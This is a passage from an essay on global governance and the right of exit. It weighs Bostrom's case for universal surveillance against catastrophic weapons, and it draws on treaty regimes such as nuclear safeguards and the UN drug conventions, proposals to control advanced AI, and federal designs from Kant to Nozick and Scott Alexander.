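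Universal monitoring would also be hard to confine to one weapon. In Bostrom's extreme version, everyone has a device worn around the neck, and software interprets its video and sound and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price by reducing ordinary crime.

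But governments decide what counts as an ordinary crime. More than 60 countries punish sex between men, and a gay man in one of them has some refuge without emigrating because the police can't see into his bedroom. Bostrom grants that surveillance could stop people with unpopular beliefs or ways of life from "finding refuge in anonymity".

Bostrom suggests a partial remedy called structured transparency. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with faces blurred where possible. If the software reported only attempts to make a certain germ, a dissident would have little to fear from it. But whoever controlled the software could change what it looked for, and the same cameras could detect leaflets. Bostrom leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work.

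If monitoring was incomplete, he says, governments might try something harsher, such as locking up anyone judged, on unreliable signs, to have a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. After a few cities had been destroyed, he expects strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, that comes to about 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide. None of the innocent prisoners could expect asylum abroad, because every country would have to apply the same rule.

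### Why the free haven has to go

Bostrom writes that if one release of a germ could kill billions, a country that protected its people's freedom or privacy by refusing to monitor them would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it governed them admirably in every other way. "Delinquent" is a harsh word for a state that is trying to protect liberty, but his reasoning is hard to fault given his assumptions.

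If one person in a million is a would-be mass murderer, the world has about 8,000 of them, and Iceland, with about 400,000 inhabitants, probably has none. But if every country except Iceland monitored its people perfectly, and one in twenty of the 8,000 moved there to avoid monitoring, Iceland would have 400, about a thousand times as many as expected from its own population. Monitoring 99.99 per cent of the world's people would therefore remove much less than 99.99 per cent of the danger.

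The authority could try to isolate Iceland instead of monitoring it. It could stop foreigners from moving there, but then Icelanders would keep their freedom without being able to offer it to anyone else. Or it could let people in and never let them out, but this containment would have to work perfectly to stop an airborne germ. It could not simply admit the dissidents and turn away the attackers, because both would come to escape the authority's monitoring.

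This argument does not apply to every global problem. Bostrom points out that dangerous levels of greenhouse gases take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. A climate authority could therefore leave Iceland alone. An authority that guarded plutonium could do the same once its inspectors were satisfied that Iceland had no reactor or reprocessing plant. An authority would have to eliminate the haven only if almost anyone could cause the catastrophe, one success would be enough and nobody could limit the damage in time.

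Governments can influence whether a technology meets these conditions. For example, they could require laboratories to order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting each one buy a machine that makes it. Bostrom recommends such steps, along with background checks and licences for amateur biologists. They make something commonplace scarce and traceable, so that a materials ban can work. A dissident with no use for synthetic DNA would hardly notice. He warns that this kind of protection covers only some dangers and may be temporary. That gives people who value exit a good reason to want it early, since nobody has to monitor everyone while the ingredients stay scarce.

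Bostrom also thinks a monitoring system might have to exist before anyone knew of the danger. A week after a new laboratory result was published, a blogger could explain how to misuse it, leaving governments hours or days to respond. A reliable system would take many years to build. The authority could keep the system on standby, but people would then live with some of the drawbacks of universal monitoring even if the black ball never came.

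### Is monitoring the only answer?

Some critics read Bostrom as recommending universal monitoring. His defenders reply that he only says what would be necessary if a particular kind of technology appeared. The defenders are mostly right, since he states that he offers no judgement on the overall balance of the arguments. But the critics' reading is somewhat understandable, because his summary of policy implications says civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with such inventions.

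The critics also object that cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from an engineered germ without surveillance. The defenders answer that a black ball, by definition, devastates civilisation by default, so a germ that masks could stop would not be one. Although this follows from the definition, it doesn't help a health minister who has just learned of a dangerous germ and has to guess whether masks will be enough. If she is too pessimistic, her country gives up its privacy unnecessarily.

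Critics also object that an authority with the power to prevent a disaster might not use it. Many governments could stop subsidising fossil fuels but don't. An authority that has to stay in power to do its job also has a reason to suppress opponents, and perhaps to hold back inventions that could make someone else powerful. Defenders of such an authority suggest that the world might need intense monitoring only for a dangerous period, until better protection arrived. Critics reply that this assumes somebody could make the authority give up its powers afterwards.

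The critics have the stronger argument in this last exchange. Under universal monitoring, people who wanted their privacy back could not organise in private, and there would be no unmonitored country to support them. But this objection is about what the monitors would do with their power, and it does not show that the world could survive an easily made weapon without them.

In their defence of a "world system of governance", Jebari and Adler consider a voluntary union of sovereign states and a centralised world state quite similar for preventing extinction. None of the four objections they answer concerns people who might want to leave. Their view still helps the case for exit, because if a voluntary union would do about as well, there is little reason to accept the greater losses of a world state.

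Jebari and Adler also cite the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who argues that only a world state would be stable in the long run, partly because it could stop countries from opting out. They use this stability to support their case, but someone worried about misrule would see it as a drawback.

### Inspectors who leave most policy alone

Nuclear safeguards are the closest existing equivalent to a materials ban. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the records, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect whether a country diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, either of which is roughly enough for one bomb. More than 140 countries have also accepted a protocol that lets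 inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

Nuclear safeguards are intrusive for the people who run inspected sites, but these sites number only in the low thousands, and almost nobody else meets an inspector. Governments also remain free to choose different energy policies. On 15 April 2023 Germany shut down its last three reactors, and the next day Finland began regular production at a new one, then the largest in Europe. Both countries were under safeguards, and other governments can learn from the results.

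The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, reaches further into ordinary industry because many useful chemicals can also be weapons. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so companies can still make pesticides and medicines. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit commercial plants. They also watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes in all, by July 2023. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The other country cannot refuse, though it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years.

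These two systems leave the five protections almost untouched. People can flee from one member to another, governments can compete for investors, and a dictatorship in one country does not spread through the inspectorate to the rest. This is partly because the inspectors have so little power. They can report a violation, but they must leave any use of force to states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, and in 2017 its air force killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, a nerve agent, according to a joint investigation by the United Nations and the inspectorate.

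A global authority would need enough force to defeat North Korea's army. With that much force, it could also overrule most other governments on matters unrelated to weapons. The nuclear safeguards system shows that inspectors can be very intrusive about plutonium while ignoring everything else, but it is much weaker evidence that a body with its own army would stay as narrowly focused.

A materials ban also works badly against small groups that can buy what they need. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. It had made the sarin from chemicals it bought through front companies. Inspectors could not have discovered this by counting a government's declared stockpile.

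### A worldwide ban on drugs

People can grow or make illegal drugs at home, so the United Nations drug conventions are a useful test of how a worldwide prohibition affects what countries can learn. The main one, the Single Convention of 1961, requires its members to limit drugs such as cannabis and cocaine to medical and scientific purposes. A member that wants to test selling cannabis to adults in shops therefore has to break the rules, change them or leave the convention.

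Bolivia tried to change the convention's rules and then left it. Indigenous people in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years. According to *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026), the leaves typically contain 0.2 to 0.8 per cent cocaine, and chewing them has a mild effect comparable to that of coffee. The convention nevertheless puts the leaf in the same category as cocaine and required members to abolish chewing.

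In March 2009 President Evo Morales proposed deleting that requirement. Bolivia's UN ambassador said in Global Issues' *Bolivia could leave U.N. convention* (2011) that seventeen countries objected, and that most of them had nothing against chewing coca but feared the amendment would damage the convention's integrity. This is an important obstacle to experiments under any common rule. A government may oppose another country's exception even if it thinks the exception harmless, because others might then ask for their own.

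In June 2011, Bolivia gave notice that it would withdraw from a UN drug treaty. TNI/WOLA's *Bolivia Withdraws from the UN Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2011) calls this the first step of its kind in the history of these treaties. Bolivia planned to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that a country does not accept a particular obligation. To stop it, 61 of the 183 members would have had to object within a year, according to UNODC's *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention*.

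Only fifteen countries objected to Bolivia's reservation, including the United States, Russia and Britain. The United Nations' notice, *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as Amended by the Protocol* (2013), records that Bolivia became a member again on 10 February 2013, a little over 13 months after its withdrawal took effect. The reservation, which applies only within Bolivia, lets Bolivians chew coca leaves, make tea from them, and grow and trade as much coca as these uses require.

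In 2023 Bolivia asked the World Health Organization to review the coca leaf's status worldwide. Its experts found that traditional chewing and coca tea do not appear to pose significant risks to public health. But they recommended no change, WHO (2026) reports, because cocaine is easy and profitable to extract from the leaf and the world cocaine market is growing quickly. Jelsma argues that this disregards the scientific evidence and the rights of Indigenous peoples. The experts had a real reason to control the leaf as well as the drug, just as weapons inspectors have reason to count uranium as well as bombs. Still, people in most of the world cannot legally try coca tea to see whether it suits them as well as coffee.

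Canada legalised cannabis without withdrawing from the UN drug conventions that prohibit it. In May 2018 its foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, told a parliamentary committee that legalisation would contravene obligations under all three conventions. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2018), she said that withdrawing would be excessive, because the conventions regulate more than a hundred substances, including many involved in Canada's opioid crisis. A senator quoted a professor's warning that countries cannot pick and choose among treaties without encouraging others to do the same. Canada seems to have faced few consequences. Freeland said that a week after the government introduced its bill, other countries re-elected Canada to the UN's drug commission with the second-highest number of votes.

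According to UNODC's *Cannabis legalization and regulations*, by December 2025 people could legally produce and sell cannabis for non-medical use in Canada, Uruguay and 28 jurisdictions in the United States. Many other governments have taken the smaller step of no longer treating drug use as a crime. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), from a network that campaigns for drug reform, counts some form of decriminalisation in 69 jurisdictions in 39 countries.

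Germany's cannabis law shows how a treaty can narrow a policy experiment without preventing it. The government first planned licensed shops throughout the country, but according to CMS's *Cannabis law and legislation in Germany*, there were doubts that this plan was compatible with international and European law. The law that took effect in April 2024 instead lets adults grow cannabis at home or in non-commercial clubs. Even this may violate the UN drug conventions. The Bundestag's research service quotes the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the conventions, as warning that allowing non-medical use is inconsistent with them. Oppermann (2025), in *The Legalisation of Cannabis in Germany*, also thinks Germany risks violating its commitments.

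The convention only partly explains the lack of variety. European law was also an obstacle to cannabis shops in Germany, and many governments would have banned the drug without any treaty. But no country legalised the whole supply of cannabis until Uruguay did so in 2013, more than fifty years after the convention. If governments had been freer to differ, people would probably have learned much earlier how legal sales affect health and crime.

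Opponents of legalisation have also learned from these trials. In 2023 the control board warned that legal cannabis seems to increase consumption and make people, especially the young, less aware of the risks. The UN Information Service (2023) supports the warning with evidence from the United States. The board considers legalisation there a breach of the conventions, but if it had been able to enforce them, it would have had less evidence for its own view.

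The rules are loosening partly because states no longer agree about them. The UN's drug commission used to adopt every resolution by consensus. INCB (2026), the board's latest annual report, says the commission voted on resolutions for the first time in 2024 and that its members asked for a vote on every draft in 2025. An independent panel of 19 experts is now preparing recommendations for a review in 2029, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes Over Development* (2026).

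INCB also describes a problem that a ban on weapons could share. Synthetic drugs are easier to make and hide than plant-based ones, and the chemicals used to make them often have legal uses too. A small laboratory is much harder for police to find than a coca field, which they can spot from the air. If weapons became similarly easy to make and hide, enforcing a ban on materials could come to require monitoring everyone, even if the list of prohibitions stayed the same.

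The other problem is access to medicine. People in North America and Europe use most of the world's morphine, while patients in many poorer countries go without adequate pain relief. The board says the raw materials are plentiful and suggests that some governments underestimate how much their patients need. A ban on dangerous germs could likewise slow vaccine research in countries whose officials handled the paperwork badly.

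Canada could run its cannabis trial because nobody could compel it to stop, and Bolivia won its exception by leaving the treaty and rejoining it. An authority that could enforce its rules everywhere might have prevented both. That would be a serious loss in cannabis policy, but nobody should want a similar trial with a germ that could kill billions.

### When states help one another find exiles

Refuge can shrink even without a global authority, as governments get better at helping one another. Interpol, the international police organisation, has 196 member countries. When a member asks, it can publish a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find a suspect and hold him for extradition. Interpol has no officers who make arrests, and each country decides how much legal weight to give a notice. Interpol's constitution also forbids it to take part in political cases.

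Interpol still issues some notices in political cases. Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who said that police in Bahrain had tortured him, fled in 2014 and later received refugee status in Australia, where he publicly criticised a member of Bahrain's royal family. In November 2018 he flew to Thailand on his honeymoon, and police arrested him on a red notice requested by Bahrain. Interpol withdrew the notice within days because its rules protect refugees from the country they fled. Thailand still held him for more than two months, until a campaign by Australia and footballers around the world persuaded it to release him.

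Researchers use the term transnational repression for governments' pursuit of their critics abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical incidents, such as assassinations, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations, between 2014 and 2024. It attributed them to 48 governments acting in 103 countries. China was responsible for 272, more than any other country. In many cases the host government helped by detaining or deporting the exile.

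These incidents are few compared with the tens of millions of refugees. But the count includes only physical incidents that became public. It leaves out spyware, threats to relatives at home, and people who never spoke up because they had heard what happened to someone else. An exile's safety abroad depends on the host country's willingness to refuse the home government.

An enforcement regime would need something like red notices that no country could refuse, since a host that protected a bomb-maker would defeat its purpose. Under a materials ban, this power would cover a short list of offences, and the main danger would be that a government could falsely accuse its critics of them. Requiring a court to see evidence before any arrest could catch many of these false charges. Universal monitoring would be much more dangerous for exiles because it would record where each of them lived, so Bahrain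 could have found al-Araibi before he travelled for his honeymoon.

### Proposals to control advanced AI

As of late 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a company or state may build, and international efforts consist mainly of voluntary commitments and talks between governments. The most detailed treaty proposals begin as a materials ban. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft that would cap the computation used to train a model and require monitoring of all but small clusters of advanced chips. Only a few factories can make these chips, so inspectors could plausibly trace them. But the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which inspectors couldn't trace in the same way. If better methods halved the number of chips needed every year, a model that now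 needs 10,000 of them would need about ten after a decade. Inspectors would then have to search offices and homes, and the ban would have become something close to universal monitoring.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a rule keeping AI in a few hands would be very hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient by strengthening many separate defences close to where an attack would do damage. Better email filters, for instance, can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Their alternative would leave all five protections in place, but it depends on their view that AI will spread slowly enough, and remain controllable enough, for institutions to adapt. It would also be little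 help against a weapon that killed people before any defence was ready.

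## Federal and subsidiary designs for a global authority

A narrow mandate limits what a global authority may decide. A constitution can further limit the loss of exit and competition between states by dividing power among many governments, either beneath the authority or in place of it. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have proposed many such designs, which differ most over who would hold the weapons and what would stay local. Only some of them would create a body able to compel every state.

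### Which tasks need a centre

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it adequately. Under the version in the European Union's treaties, the Union should generally act only where its members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

The economist Wallace Oates offered a more exact test than "well enough" in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If one region's policy doesn't affect the others and a larger scale saves no money, people are at least as well off when each region chooses the policy that suits it as under any uniform policy, and usually better off. So a task should go to the centre only if the harm from spillovers between regions, plus any savings from scale, outweighs the loss from treating different places alike.

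In a hypothetical world of ten equal regions, each must decide whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop anyone from assembling a deadly germ. Screening costs a region 3 a year and prevents expected damage of 20, which would fall equally on all ten. A region that screens therefore spends 3 to save itself only 2, so it chooses not to. If every region reasons this way, each saves 3 but suffers damage of 20, leaving it 17 worse off than if all had screened. A uniform rule would be stricter than some regions need, which might cost each of them 1 on average. This is far less than the 17 each region loses without screening, so the task belongs at the centre.

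School curricula, by contrast, should stay with the regions. Regions have different languages, histories and religions, so a single world syllabus might impose a loss of 5 on each of them. Letting each region decide has spillovers, because employers in one region hire people who went to school in another, but the resulting loss might be only 1.

Oates assumed that a central government would impose the same policy everywhere. In principle it could vary policy by region, but he later argued that central officials know too little about local conditions and that politics makes it hard for them to treat regions differently. Nor is a central government always needed to manage spillovers, the effects of one region's policies on others. A few neighbours can often negotiate an agreement, as states did over the minimum tax, though bargaining works poorly when one region's refusal endangers everybody.

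One problem with using this test to design a world authority is that almost anything spills over across borders if officials look hard enough. A history syllabus that teaches children to hate their neighbours may lead to a war, and a biology course may teach students how to assemble a virus. The sensible answer is to regulate only the dangerous laboratory skills, but somebody has to decide which skills are dangerous.

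The other problem is that the test assumes well-meaning governments, so it leaves out what people lose when they can no longer escape a bad one. Anyone who values exit should therefore ask for a wide margin before handing a task to a global authority. DNA screening, at 17 against 1, easily has one. A task at 3 against 2 would pass Oates's test but might not be worth the lost protection.

### Leagues and unions without a ruler

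In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant proposed a league of states to end war and secure its members' freedom. Members would keep their own forces and laws, and the league would have no power to compel them. He wanted standing armies to be replaced eventually by citizens who train voluntarily to defend their country. He also ruled out using force to change another state's constitution, so neighbouring states could do little to help the victims of a tyranny beyond setting a good example.

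Separate states could, however, offer refuge. Under Kant's rule of hospitality, a foreigner has a right to visit but not to settle, and a state may turn him away only if it can do so "without causing his destruction". Under this rule, the governments that met at Evian in 1938 would have had a duty to take in many of the Jews they refused. If separate states kept the rule, they would protect refugees much better than states do now.

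Kant was not fully satisfied with his league. He thought reason required states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and form a growing state that would eventually include every nation. Because states didn't want this, he settled for a "negative surrogate", an alliance that holds off war but is always in danger of failing. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads the league as a stage on the way to a world republic, but scholars still disagree about whether Kant intended this. Kant also praised a peace that rests on lively competition, and contrasted it with the peace a despot gets by exhausting everyone.

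A league of this kind isn't a global authority, since any member can ignore it. It would keep all five protections but could do nothing about a member that refused to inspect its laboratories.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for a stronger order that still has no ruler. He argues that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy and hierarchy, and that new technology keeps enlarging the area over which they must do so. A city wall was once enough, but nuclear missiles have extended that area to the whole planet. Deudney calls his alternative "negarchy", which a review for the Carnegie Council describes as an order that rests mainly on mutual restraints.

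His historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had a small army and no monopoly on legitimate force, because the states had their own militias. But the states had given up too much independence to count as separate countries. In the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to put their militias under federal command. A president would have met the same obstacle whether he wanted to become a dictator or had a good reason to call on the militias.

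Mutual restraint with nuclear weapons might mean that no country could launch a missile without a key held by an officer from another country. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts Deudney's approach, which relies on internal balances of power and strong arms control institutions, with the view that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war.

Mutual restraint between governments suits missiles because few governments have them and each can watch the others. It is much less clear how governments could make one another detect a pathogen in a private home. The American example is also discouraging, since it ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

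### Sovereignty on several levels

Most federal schemes still have one dominant level, usually the nation. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1992) proposes to remove it by spreading governmental authority, and people's loyalty, over many territorial units nested inside one another. Someone in Lyon might be equally a citizen of a town, a province, a country, a continental union and the world, and none of these would have the final say on everything.

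Pogge's design appeals to people worried about misrule because victims would always have another government to turn to. If a province began to torture its critics, the towns within it, the provinces beside it and the country above it would already have courts, budgets and police, so a critic might find protection without moving. Scholars in early modern Europe similarly set towns, universities and princes against one another, but Pogge would build the rivalry into the constitution.

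Dufek (2013), in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, doubts that such schemes can achieve their supporters' aims without a ruler at the top. If everyone in the world has a claim to a fair share of its wealth, somebody must be able to make the rich pay. Dufek draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thinks that sharing the duty of justice among several levels would be unstable, and that it would be unclear why people owed one another equal treatment if no common authority could enforce it. Supporters could avoid this objection by asking for less, such as a guarantee of basic rights alone.

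Dufek is writing about economic justice, but the objection is at least as strong for weapons. Suppose a country wants to search a laboratory that handles dangerous germs, and the town that licenses the laboratory refuses. If neither can overrule the other, the search doesn't happen, and if one can, sovereignty over dangerous germs isn't dispersed. A constitution could still disperse sovereignty over everything else, including roads and pensions, as Oates's test would recommend.

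### Overlapping governments

In *Unraveling the Central State*, Hooghe and Marks (2003) distinguish two ways to divide authority. In one, durable general-purpose governments each cover their own territory, as in an ordinary federation. In the other, many bodies each do a single task, their boundaries cross, and people can create or abolish them as needs change.

Much of the thinking about the second kind comes from Vincent and Elinor Ostrom and their colleagues. American metropolitan areas contained dozens of overlapping cities, counties and special districts, which reformers considered a mess and wanted to merge. In a 1961 article, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that such a "polycentric" area can work well if its governments compete, make contracts with one another, and have some central place to settle their disputes. Lakewood, California, for example, bought its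 policing from Los Angeles County instead of setting up its own force, and could switch to another provider if it was unhappy.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied police departments to test the claim that having many departments in one area made policing worse, and found no support for it. Smaller departments often did better at patrols and at answering calls, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. These results roughly fit Oates's test and show that a single service can need several scales at once, as when a city runs its own patrols but shares a laboratory with its neighbours.

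She later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, firms and countries should not wait for a global treaty before cutting their emissions. That is good advice for emissions, because every cut helps, but not for engineered germs, because one careless inspectorate is enough to let one escape. Polycentric governance also assumes that somebody can settle disputes between the centres. On a world scale, that could be a court that states obey voluntarily or one backed by an army, but a system with the second kind of court would contain a global authority.

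The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger took the idea of single-task governments furthest in *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999). They called their units "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions". Each one performs a task, such as running schools or treating sewage, over whatever area suits that task, and has its own elected leaders and taxes. Towns, and in some cases individuals, can leave one jurisdiction and join another that does the same job. Switzerland already has something similar, since some school districts levy taxes and have different boundaries from the municipalities. Frey and colleagues returned to the idea in *Future European Alliance* (2018), which proposes building European institutions out of such units so that Europe's many regional, religious and ethnic groups can keep their identities.

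This design solves a long-standing problem with exit by letting people leave an authority without leaving their homes. A town that is unhappy with its school authority can switch to another while every family stays in its house. This should give residents much more leverage over the authorities that serve them, including residents who cannot afford to emigrate or who have to look after a parent.

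The right to switch jurisdictions is safe only where the people who switch bear the consequences. A laboratory that could choose its own inspectors would have a reason to choose the most lenient ones. A jurisdiction that regulates germs would have to cover everyone and let nobody leave, so it would face no competition.

### A central power that guarantees the right to leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people differ too much for there to be a single best possible society. He therefore gives the central power a different role, which is to provide a framework within which people can found whatever communities they like.

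He starts from an imaginary case in which people can create any society they can think of, and anyone in it can leave for another. A society lasts only if none of its members would rather live in another that would accept them. If a doctor contributes 100 units of value to her society and gets 60 in return, another society can offer her 80, and the bidding continues until she gets about what she contributes, so no society can exploit her for long.

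In practice, moving is expensive and the choice of communities is limited, so she will get less than this. A harsher consequence is that somebody with a serious illness who costs every community more than he contributes will attract no bids. As in the exit game, a right to leave protects people because others want to have them, so it does little for people no community wants.

Nozick's communities could be socialist, monastic or strictly traditional, even though he thought a state should be none of these. The central authority would stop them from attacking one another, settle the disputes they couldn't settle themselves, and enforce each person's right to leave. For a global authority, the most important part of the design is how to control a body strong enough to do all this. Nozick left that question aside because, as he admitted, he had nothing to add to what others had written about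 federations and the separation of powers.

The blogger Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an unsettled group of islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives found a community that shows only wholesome films, and libertarians found one without business regulations. All of them belong to a united government called UniGov, which has several tasks:

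- It commands an army, to which every community contributes, and uses it against anyone who invades a neighbour.
- It stops communities from harming others indirectly, for example by emitting too much carbon, and can use the army for this too.
- It prevents people from broadcasting into a community that wants to keep out certain media.
- It flies anyone who wants to leave a community to a new home, free of charge, and punishes communities that try to hold on to their members.

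Alexander pays particular attention to children, who never chose the community they grew up in. A lesbian whose parents belong to a strict Christian colony can walk into a UniGov embassy and be on another island the next day. To make sure children know they can leave, UniGov sends a teacher to every community to tell them about the others. Communities may turn newcomers away, but the capital, which UniGov runs itself, has to accept everyone.

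That last rule is the best feature of the design. Daniel Sharp objected that a bare right to emigrate is worth little unless somewhere decent will admit you, and under this rule the capital always will. For most of the world's people, this would be a better refuge than any they have today, unless they were fleeing UniGov itself.

Alexander's claim that UniGov does very little is hard to accept. It has the only army that matters, collects taxes, enforces strict laws on raising children, teaches a compulsory class and polices what people broadcast. Its power to prevent indirect harm can be interpreted as broadly as Oates's spillovers. The ban on unwanted broadcasts would also have applied to the smugglers who carried forbidden books back into eighteenth-century France. In the story, people love UniGov and a benevolent wizard set it up, so nobody has to ask what would happen if worse people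 took control of it.

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 blog post, uses UniGov as a model for agencies that deal with nuclear weapons, AI and climate change. It argues that the more urgent a problem is, the narrower the agency's task should be. If nuclear inspectors promoted gay rights in Iran, for instance, Iran would stop cooperating and might end up with a bomb. This gives governments a good practical reason to keep mandates narrow, separate from any concern about tyranny.

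Alexander himself doubts that people would move. The real world has no empty islands. Canada is next door to the United States, most Canadians speak the same language, and many Americans prefer Canada's policies, yet hardly any of them move there because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. Constantin (2014), in *Exit Voice and Empire*, gives another reason to expect less splitting up than Alexander imagines. Large organisations offer advantages that small ones lack, as empires did with common roads, laws and measures, so it often makes more sense to shift an existing organisation slightly towards what you want than to start a new one.

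### Could internal exit grow?

For someone who values exit, the strongest argument for a common authority is that exit is so limited today. Somin concedes in his Cato Institute article that a world government might remove the barriers between states. People would then have more choice on every issue still left to national and regional governments.

Somin writes in Cato Unbound's *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* that economists estimate free migration would roughly double the world's output, and that even a gain of 25 or 50 per cent would exceed what almost any other policy could achieve. The economist Michael Clemens reviewed four such estimates in 2011, which ranged from 67 to 147 per cent of world output.

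These figures depend mainly on two assumptions. One is that workers produce more largely because of where they work, so a bricklayer who moves from Haiti to the United States soon produces nearly as much as an American bricklayer. The other is that people keep moving until most of the wage difference has disappeared, which could mean billions of migrants.

The gain in world output from migration depends heavily on how many people move. Suppose one billion people live in rich countries and produce $50,000 each, while seven billion live in poorer ones and produce $10,000 each. World output is then $120 trillion. If two billion people move from poorer to rich countries and then produce $35,000 each, output rises by $50 trillion, or 42 per cent. If only 400 million move, it rises by $10 trillion, or 8 per cent.

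The lower number may be closer to the truth. Frédéric Docquier, Joël Machado and Khalid Sekkat (2015) used surveys that asked people whether they wanted to emigrate, and found about 400 million who did. They estimated that open borders would raise world output by about 12 per cent, which would still be a very large gain but far less than a doubling. All these estimates could also be too high if so many newcomers weakened the institutions that make rich countries productive, as the economist George Borjas has warned.

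Migration within the European Union supports the lower estimates. The Union's citizens may live and work in any member country, and wages in Luxembourg are several times those in Bulgaria, yet only about 3 per cent of the Union's population are citizens of a member country other than the one they live in. The Union also shows that separate countries can open their borders to one another by treaty. Somin prefers this route because it expands migration without the risks of a world government.

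Somin's doubt that a world government would allow free movement has some basis in history. The Soviet Union used internal passports to control who could live in Moscow. In China, migrants from the countryside often cannot send their children to city schools on the same terms as local families. Democracies also restrict movement, though less directly. Somin reckons that the United States could raise its output by 9 per cent or more if it removed the zoning and licensing rules that keep people from moving to its most productive places.

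A democratic world state might still do better than he expects. Rich countries have only about a sixth of the world's people, and the rest have an obvious interest in being allowed to move. But rich countries can foresee being outvoted, and they would probably refuse to join unless they kept control of their borders. An authority that could only ban certain weapons would also have no power over immigration. To gain more internal exit, people would have to accept a much broader mandate, which would put more of their other protections at risk.

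### Hayek on federation

If people and capital could move freely within a world federation, its member states would have less power over their citizens. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued this about federations in general in *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (1939).

He imagined a group of states with a common market. A member could not keep up the price of its farmers' wheat, because cheaper wheat would arrive from the next state. If it taxed factories heavily, their owners would move them. Even a limit on working hours or child labour would be hard for one state to maintain alone.

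Hayek thought the federal government would mostly not take over these powers, because people help their own countrymen more willingly than strangers. He asked whether a French peasant would pay more for fertiliser to support the British chemical industry. Because people would agree so little about whom to help, he expected the federation to do less than its members had done. Its main economic task would be to stop members from interfering with trade, and people would have less government at both levels.

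Hayek regarded this as a benefit, but his example of child labour shows why others may not. His prediction about the federal level has held up only in part. The European Union never became a planned economy, but its members have agreed on more than he expected, and it regulates a great deal. For example, it generally limits working hours to an average of 48 a week.

Disagreement among a world authority's peoples would restrain the centre only on matters where they disagree. Few people would object to stopping a germ that could kill everyone, so on Hayek's reasoning the centre would be least restrained in the area where Bostrom wants it to be powerful.

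### Where internal exit stops

American history shows how internal exit can help people living under oppressive state governments. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million Black Americans left the South, where state laws segregated them and kept most of them from voting. They needed no visa to move to Chicago or New York. Some Southern employers raised wages to keep their workers, so the migration probably also helped people who stayed.

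Before the Civil War, people who escaped from slavery in Virginia were still not safe in Pennsylvania, which had abolished it. The federal constitution required states to hand back people who had fled, and an 1850 law sent federal officers to enforce this and punished anyone who helped a fugitive. Moving to another state could protect people from their own state's laws but not from the federal government, so thousands went on to Canada.

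Internal exit protects people from regional authorities but not from a central authority that can compel them, however many communities the design contains. The lesbian daughter in Alexander's story is safe from her parents' colony because UniGov is stronger than the colony. If UniGov itself wanted to arrest her, she could not take refuge in its embassy.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the centre would fail. Suppose that 20 per cent of the world's people live under bad governments now, and that one in ten of them escapes to a decent country, leaving 18 per cent under misrule. In a federation with open borders, half might escape, leaving 10 per cent. But whenever the centre falls into misrule, everybody is under misrule. On average, the federation leaves fewer people under misrule only if its centre is badly governed less than about 9 per cent of the time. A centre that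 stayed well governed for 500 years on average, and then took 50 years to recover, would narrowly fail this test.

If the centre did as badly as the 20 per cent assumed for ordinary governments, 28 per cent of people would be under misrule on average, and the federation would be clearly worse than the present world. The calculation is harsh on a federation whose centre has a narrow mandate, because a bad weapons inspectorate harms people far less than a bad world government. (A right to secede would restore external exit, but a region that left to avoid inspection would become the haven that Bostrom's argument rules out.)

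Some protections survive under a central authority better than refuge does. A federation, for example, could keep much of the learning that comes from comparing policies, since ten regions may be enough if they really differ. The table assumes that each design works as its author intended and that any central authority stays within its limits.

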